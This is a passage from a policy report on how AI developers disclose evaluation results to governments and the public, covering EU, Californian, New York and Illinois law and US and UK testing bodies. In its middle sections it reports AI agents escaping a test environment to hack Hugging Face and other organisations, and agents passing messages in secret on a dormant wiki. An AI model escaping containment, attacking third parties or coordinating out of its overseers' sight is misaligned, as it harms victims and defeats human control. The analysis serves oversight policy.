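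Giving every laboratory a veto would create the opposite problem. If publication would do good, and each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is again a 41% chance of the wrong outcome. This time the finding is withheld because the most pessimistic laboratory decides. A majority vote avoids both extremes, but the laboratories first have to know that they hold the same finding, and rivals don't usually tell each other. A government that receives reports from all of them can see that the findings match.

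### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models in 2026 when they discovered weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. In a joint statement published on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when" (Anthropic, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks began in the summer, and that Google also told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, about unexpectedly fast progress in the relevant mathematics.

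The government made its first public statement on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. They didn't name the affected standards.

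Later reports said the NSA had gone further and asked the companies to stop this research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused it at the agency's request. VandeHei also reports a request but says it was unclear whether every company complied. The Reuters sources also said the NSA was considering rules for future work, including security clearances for researchers and a first look at any significant finding.

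The NSA's position is less clear. On 8 December it disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research.

The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They defended the testing by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cited an article published the day before by Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award.

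*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution in disclosing a discovery from slowing discovery itself, two things the reported request had joined. Goldwasser supports cautious disclosure, particularly when people need time to assess a finding and protect their systems. She opposes slowing discovery because cryptography earns trust by surviving determined attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

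The NSA's position has some merit. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and a pause means fewer new discoveries to steal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this area. But a pause doesn't protect findings that already exist, and it stops American researchers from looking for new weaknesses while researchers elsewhere continue. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause would use up most of the time that secrecy could gain.

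The argument for withholding the methods is much stronger. Organisations can move to newer encryption without knowing how the old kind fails, so publishing the methods would help attackers far more than defenders. Whether to name the affected standards is harder to decide. Defenders would learn what to replace first, but attackers, who already knew from the announcement that weaknesses existed, would learn where to look for them.

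Withholding the names also caused problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Soghoian warns that panic could push organisations into rushed upgrades, which cost more than planned ones and can take important systems down. He also understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy, so the public has to rely on hints from people who may not have inside knowledge. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. Independent experts could then confirm how urgent the problem is without publishing the methods.

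## What must developers tell governments and the public by law?

The European Union and California already require the largest developers to report on severe risks from their models, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. The United States has no equivalent federal law, and developers share results with federal testers voluntarily. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that an American company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if nobody has yet suffered concrete harm.

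### The European Union

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly frontier models whose effects could spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

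The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Signing it is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the others have to show it some other way. The Code's rules on severe risks, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, centre on a Model Report that the developer sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The report must contain:

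- all evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baselines
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
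- any available reports from external evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

The samples must be random because a developer that chose its own could pick the most reassuring ones. The developer must also include any transcript that matters to understanding a risk. The AI Office therefore gets something from every layer of a result. The developer may redact only what national security law requires it to.

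The timing is less demanding. The AI Office must have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market, which gives officials no chance to question the results before release. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The public could then be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the scores. For its most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is about to replace them.

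The public gets much less. A signatory has to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary gives "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, and the signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's test of being at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

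The Act also requires providers to give companies that build products on their models documentation explaining what the models can and can't do. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a commitment to keep such documentation up to date. The Act's minimum list of contents includes intended tasks, formats and technical integration, but not evaluation results. A company that wants to know how a model scored on a biological weapons test therefore has to rely on the public summary or ask the provider.

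The Code sets four deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay", all counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. What the Code calls a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, may require the company to update its Model Report but has no reporting deadline of its own.

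These duties have applied since August 2025, although models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. A procedural law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), lets officials demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off logging so it can't watch what they test. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case.

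### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

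The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. The model must be foreseeably likely to contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits with no meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model through each step seems to fall outside all three. The law may therefore not require developers to report how much their models help human hackers, although many cyber evaluations measure this.

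A large developer must share information in three ways, one of which is publishing a safety framework. The framework describes, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds and uses outside assessors. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that redefined a threshold between two models, as Google did before assessing Gemini 3 Pro, would now have to explain the change publicly.

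When it releases a model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card counts if it contains this information. The law doesn't define "summary" or require scores, methods or transcripts, so a company could apparently comply by stating that it tested the model and found it below the threshold. But the law forbids materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

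The third document is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the developer uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends this summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law provides no other way to report results about models that the public can't yet use. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments made them confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

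Developers must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. Because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

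A developer may redact the documents it publishes as needed to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But the law doesn't require it to send the full text to anyone. A Californian official who doubts a redaction therefore has no routine way to check it, whereas the AI Office should already have the unredacted Model Report.

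### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies most of California's definitions and duties, including the rules on redaction, but is stricter in several places.

The best-known difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. New York gives a developer 72 hours from when it concludes that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its own investigation. The developer also has less control over the schedule for confidential internal-use summaries, because New York's oversight office has to agree to anything other than quarterly reports. New York also requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic,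 while California requires one that describes how the company "approaches" it.

New York also requires a form of registration. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but contains no test results. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November.

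The oversight office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can also write new rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Californian office has no such broad power. New York could use its rule-making power to specify what a "summary" of results must contain, which would fix one of the main weaknesses of both laws.

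Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the California and New York laws. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

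The Illinois duties begin in stages. Wilson Sonsini says most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and the framework and audit duties later, while Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says many of the substantive obligations start in 2028. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, a summary of the bill as passed, says developers have 72 hours to report incidents. BillTrack50 lists requirements to publish audit results and to send the state periodic summaries on internal use.

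| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties later |
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue |
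| Evaluation results for the public | Summary, where needed to manage the risk | Summary at release | Summary at release | Summary at release; audit results |
| Evaluation results for the government | Full Model Report | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use |
| Deadline for incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |

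The fines differ far more than the duties. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for failing to register. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU maximum would be $600 million, or 3% of revenue, while a $1 million state fine would be 0.005%. A state fine that small is unlikely to change a large developer's decision by itself, though a lawsuit from the state's attorney general would also bring bad publicity. California's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

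The state laws may also not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a federal executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets.

### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 shows how these rules work in practice. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models, with their usual cyber safeguards switched off, when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) states that most of the AI agents involved ran on an unreleased internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, was also involved. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026)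 records that the agents stole no customer data.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack on its systems. On 16 July it said that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, that it didn't know whose agent it was, and that it had told law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had attacked three organisations during Anthropic's tests.

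On 31 July an official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally" before they became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Without a date for OpenAI's notice, outsiders can't tell whether it met the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to give that notice. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 requires incident reports from providers of models already on the market. The main model was unreleased, and the test was internal.

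The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe, so OpenAI already had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. The Code's wording supports this. Its deadlines apply when a model's involvement led to a breach "directly or indirectly", so even a small part by Sol may have been enough. The Code also counts versions of a model without safeguards as the same model, so OpenAI couldn't easily argue that the version it was testing was a different product. The argument is weaker for the unreleased model. The Code asks signatories to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act to activities it exempts.

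California's law was also in force, but it recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly don't cover the breach. Two require death or bodily injury, one from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the other from the developer losing control of the model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and nothing reported about the breach comes near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

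The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law makes an exception for evaluations designed to bring out such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exception probably doesn't apply. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether its agents had deceived it or only got past its controls, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk. If it found both deception and a materially higher risk, it had 15 days to report. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, so the public has no easy way to learn whether OpenAI filed one.

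Other duties clearly didn't apply, or applied only weakly. The unreleased model needed no transparency report, because that duty begins at release. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally, it had to include a summary in its next confidential filing to California, possibly months later. State data-breach laws cover exposed personal information, and federal securities rules make public companies disclose a cyber incident only if it is material to investors. New York's law, which sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, wasn't yet in force and might have made no difference, since it uses California's four definitions of a reportable incident.

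A second OpenAI case involved even less measurable harm. OpenAI agents spent two months passing messages to one another on a dormant German-language wiki, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the activity on 5 September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the company later filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. It is also unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and nobody had shown any here. Yet two months of secret coordination is an important warning about how well OpenAI controls its agents. The case also showed a more basic limit of incident reporting, because companies can only report incidents they have noticed.

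### The AI Office's first requests and the research exemption

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, would not name the companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine, and the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information.

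In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's breaches. It wanted more detail and asked whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The requests made the research exemption a practical dispute. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described the open question as whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment.

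The exemption makes sense for ordinary research. A company tries out many models that it never sells, and having to report on all of them would burden the company and the regulator while telling the public little about the products it can use. But this reasoning holds only if the research stays inside the laboratory. Once a model attacks another company, the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but in the Act that phrase refers to planned trials, and an accidental escape doesn't fit it well.

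According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The question would then be whether OpenAI should have foreseen the breach, not whether it reported it on time. Legal experts doubted in October that the Act covers such failures, because both companies' incidents happened during testing. The argument looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already subject to the Act's duty to assess risks because it had been released.

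Küsters would prefer to fix the gap directly. He points out that the most demanding capability evaluations happen before release, so a rule that starts at release misses the stage when a dangerous ability is likely to first appear. Aviation authorities, by contrast, investigate accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. He suggests that the Commission say how developers should report serious incidents from testing, through the Code, through guidance on Article 55 or through a separate channel. Guidance would be quicker than amending the Act, but a company could challenge it in court if it went beyond the Act's text.

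As of 6 December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report, says they could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If it opens a case and reaches preliminary findings against a company, the company will have at least 21 days to respond before any fine. The Commission could also close the case without a penalty. Either way, it would probably have to say publicly how far it thinks the research exemption extends.

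### Making the state reports more useful

In *Trust but Verify*, an assessment published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe California's SB 53 as a way to produce evidence while the risks are still uncertain. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies then check the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" and say that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several people who worked on the assessment have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives the reports.

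The Hugging Face breach supports their concern about incidents. A law meant to gather early evidence would ideally cover cases where a model escapes and attacks a company without killing anyone, since they give regulators a chance to act before a worse one. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models that it doesn't cover, but has no similar provision for near misses involving the most powerful ones. Each year, starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. This requirement doesn't extend to the definition of a critical safety incident.

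Confidential reports filed with one state may also never reach other states. Narayan proposes that New York share its reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The plan would need no new legislation, because New York's oversight office is part of the state's financial regulator and the RAISE Act already lets the office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. The plan would also go further than California's SB 53 expressly allows. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government and to state agencies, but that provision doesn't mention internal-use summaries.

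Sharing reports with other states would help those that have no law of their own, and it could reveal patterns, such as two developers reporting the same failure to different states. But each extra recipient increases the chance of a leak. The RAISE Act exempts the reports it covers from New York's freedom-of-information law, including after the office passes them on, but that exemption doesn't by itself bind another state. Before sending reports, New York would need to check that the recipient's public-records law protected them. New York could also share incident reports more widely than internal-use summaries. A state with no AI regulator could use an incident report to protect its hospitals or power companies, but it could do little about a risk assessment of a model that only the developer's staff can use.

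## What happens when results go to governments in confidence?

The largest American developers give federal testers access to the models themselves, which the states don't get. They do this under voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in 2024, when the unit was called the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements continued in updated form. The unit has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

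According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and by May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so the testers get their own pre-mitigation results. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

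The public has seen little of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. The evaluations CAISI published were mainly of Chinese models. It reported on several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. In between, it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rated the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

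### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave the security agencies the leading role in testing. The hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had prompted much of the concern behind the order. Section 3, its central part, doesn't mention CAISI. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge and gives NIST a consulting role.

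The agencies had 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how good AI models are at cyber tasks. They also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA's director, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government rather than the company decides who learns the result.

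The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on 1 October and to sell it to everyone in November. Under the framework, it could ask the government during the summer whether the model is covered. If the NSA's director decides that it is, the company could give agencies access from about 1 September, because the order allows them up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "other trusted partners". The company and the government would together choose which banks, power companies or other partners get the model early. The order sets no separate waiting period before public release.

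The end of section 3 bars anyone from reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't claim such a power under section 3, but they keep any powers they have under other laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

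The rest of the order concerns defence and law enforcement. Federal agencies had 30 days to start strengthening military, national security and civilian government networks. CISA must help state and local authorities and critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. Other provisions cover grants, hiring cybersecurity specialists and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

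The clearinghouse could get a repair to a hospital, for example, without publishing the classified test that revealed the flaw. But the order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the 2027 financial year.

The tests leave larger gaps in coverage. They measure only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't count as a covered model. A developer can also decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service adds that the review may be too short to find every risk. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't use it to challenge a mistaken designation, nor could a hospital use it to challenge being left off the list of partners.

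Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process were still confidential six days after the agencies' deadline of 1 August. Outsiders can notice when a company moves one of its own thresholds, because those are public, but nobody outside government and the participating companies can notice a change to a classified threshold.

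### Did CAISI stop publishing?

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. The Journal's anonymous sources said this was a pause while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Gizmodo describes a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much of that work the public should see.

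Ted Budd (2026), a senator from the president's own Republican party, was among those who objected. In a letter of 26 June to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported a role for the NSA but wanted CAISI to work alongside it. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He also pointed out that CAISI had used its reports to compare Chinese models with American ones and to warn businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

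Publication has resumed in part. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July, about five weeks after the reported halt and before the framework was due. An assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, followed within a week. In September CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite it in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's own critical analysis of the model. CAISI also still publishes testing guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, NIST requests comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

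ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a widely circulated Associated Press story from 8 November, is too broad in stating that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is accurate only for evaluations of American models. NIST's list of the centre's output contains no evaluations of American models since June. It doesn't appear to contain a stand-alone one from the previous year either, although it does include a joint pre-release test with the British institute from when the centre was the US AI Safety Institute. So the halt in June seems to have interrupted reports on Chinese models for a few weeks, but it may have ended the prospect of regular public reports on American ones.

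The new reports do include American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment names two, and rates the Chinese model's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with UK AISI, does not name the strongest American models in its text. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached 28.5. In a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

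A security manager can learn from these averages that the best American models, tested with their safeguards off, can usually get most of the way through an attack on a weakly defended network. But the averages don't show which company's model poses the greatest risk if someone steals it or gets past its safeguards.

CAISI has ordinary reasons to publish more about Chinese models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI didn't need its developer's cooperation to test it and had no unreleased product to protect. Still, readers get detailed government findings about the weak safeguards of foreign products and almost nothing comparable about the American products that compete with them.

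### The White House's growing role

By July the government was reportedly influencing who could use new models as well as who could read about them. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations got early access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had previously chosen which defenders joined their early-access programmes, but their lists now reportedly needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, which CNBC's sources disputed. If the sources are right, the government had something closer to a veto over partners than the joint choice described in the order.

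The White House was also taking closer control of CAISI. In April it removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, Burns's former employer. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, whom the commerce secretary had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

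The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported in November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the news agency they feared the government might soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

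None of these reports alleges that anyone has changed a test result. But if someone did, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because they have no published results for American models to compare with other evidence.

### The dispute over British access

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

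Anthropic had already kept one model, Mythos 5.1, from the British testers at UK AISI, whose director acknowledged that the institute didn't have it. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. The reversal is therefore less well supported than the request, which a British official had confirmed.

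There is a reasonable argument for the American position. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, each additional government that tests it could leak the findings, and the US may want to repair its own networks first. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, and a delay leaves them exposed for longer if an attacker gains a similar ability in the meantime. A delay also removes a second opinion. CAISI and UK AISI had pooled their work on Kimi K3 in July, and when two institutes test the same model, each can catch the other's mistakes.

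The episode also showed that the US government could interrupt UK AISI's work with a request to two companies. UK AISI has more money than CAISI and a longer record of publishing, but it relies on developers to give it models voluntarily, and the most important developers are American.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI tests models in confidence before release, but it also publishes results for named models, including American ones, such as its scores for Claude Mythos Preview on the 32-step attack. A more recent AISI study estimated how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. That is a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between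 January and September 2025.

A hospital could use that estimate to plan. When a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, the hospital has perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with a similar skill and run it without safeguards. The study gives defenders this warning without publishing instructions for an attack.

The institute also shares methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the institute's engineering playbook for evaluators and the first guidance from an international network of ten members, including the United States. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute published technical guidance in October on gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models.

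### Is the secrecy justified?

Confidentiality probably makes developers more candid. A company has little reason to share an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if the government will publish whatever it finds, and a voluntary system needs companies to keep taking part. The Congressional Research Service expects that participants in the new framework may face more probing questions about their training data and the results of their own attack tests. They are more likely to answer if rivals won't see the answers.

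This argument supports protecting the material a company hands over more than it supports withholding the government's conclusions. UK AISI has published results for named American models, and developers have continued to give it access. The one reported interruption to that access came from the US government, and the reason given was the security of US systems, not any company's objection to publicity.

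Secret testing also lets officials use information that no company has. An agency that knows which systems a hostile state is trying to enter can test whether a model would help with that attack. Publishing the test would reveal what the agency knows, but the agency could usually say that a model had reached a threshold without describing the test.

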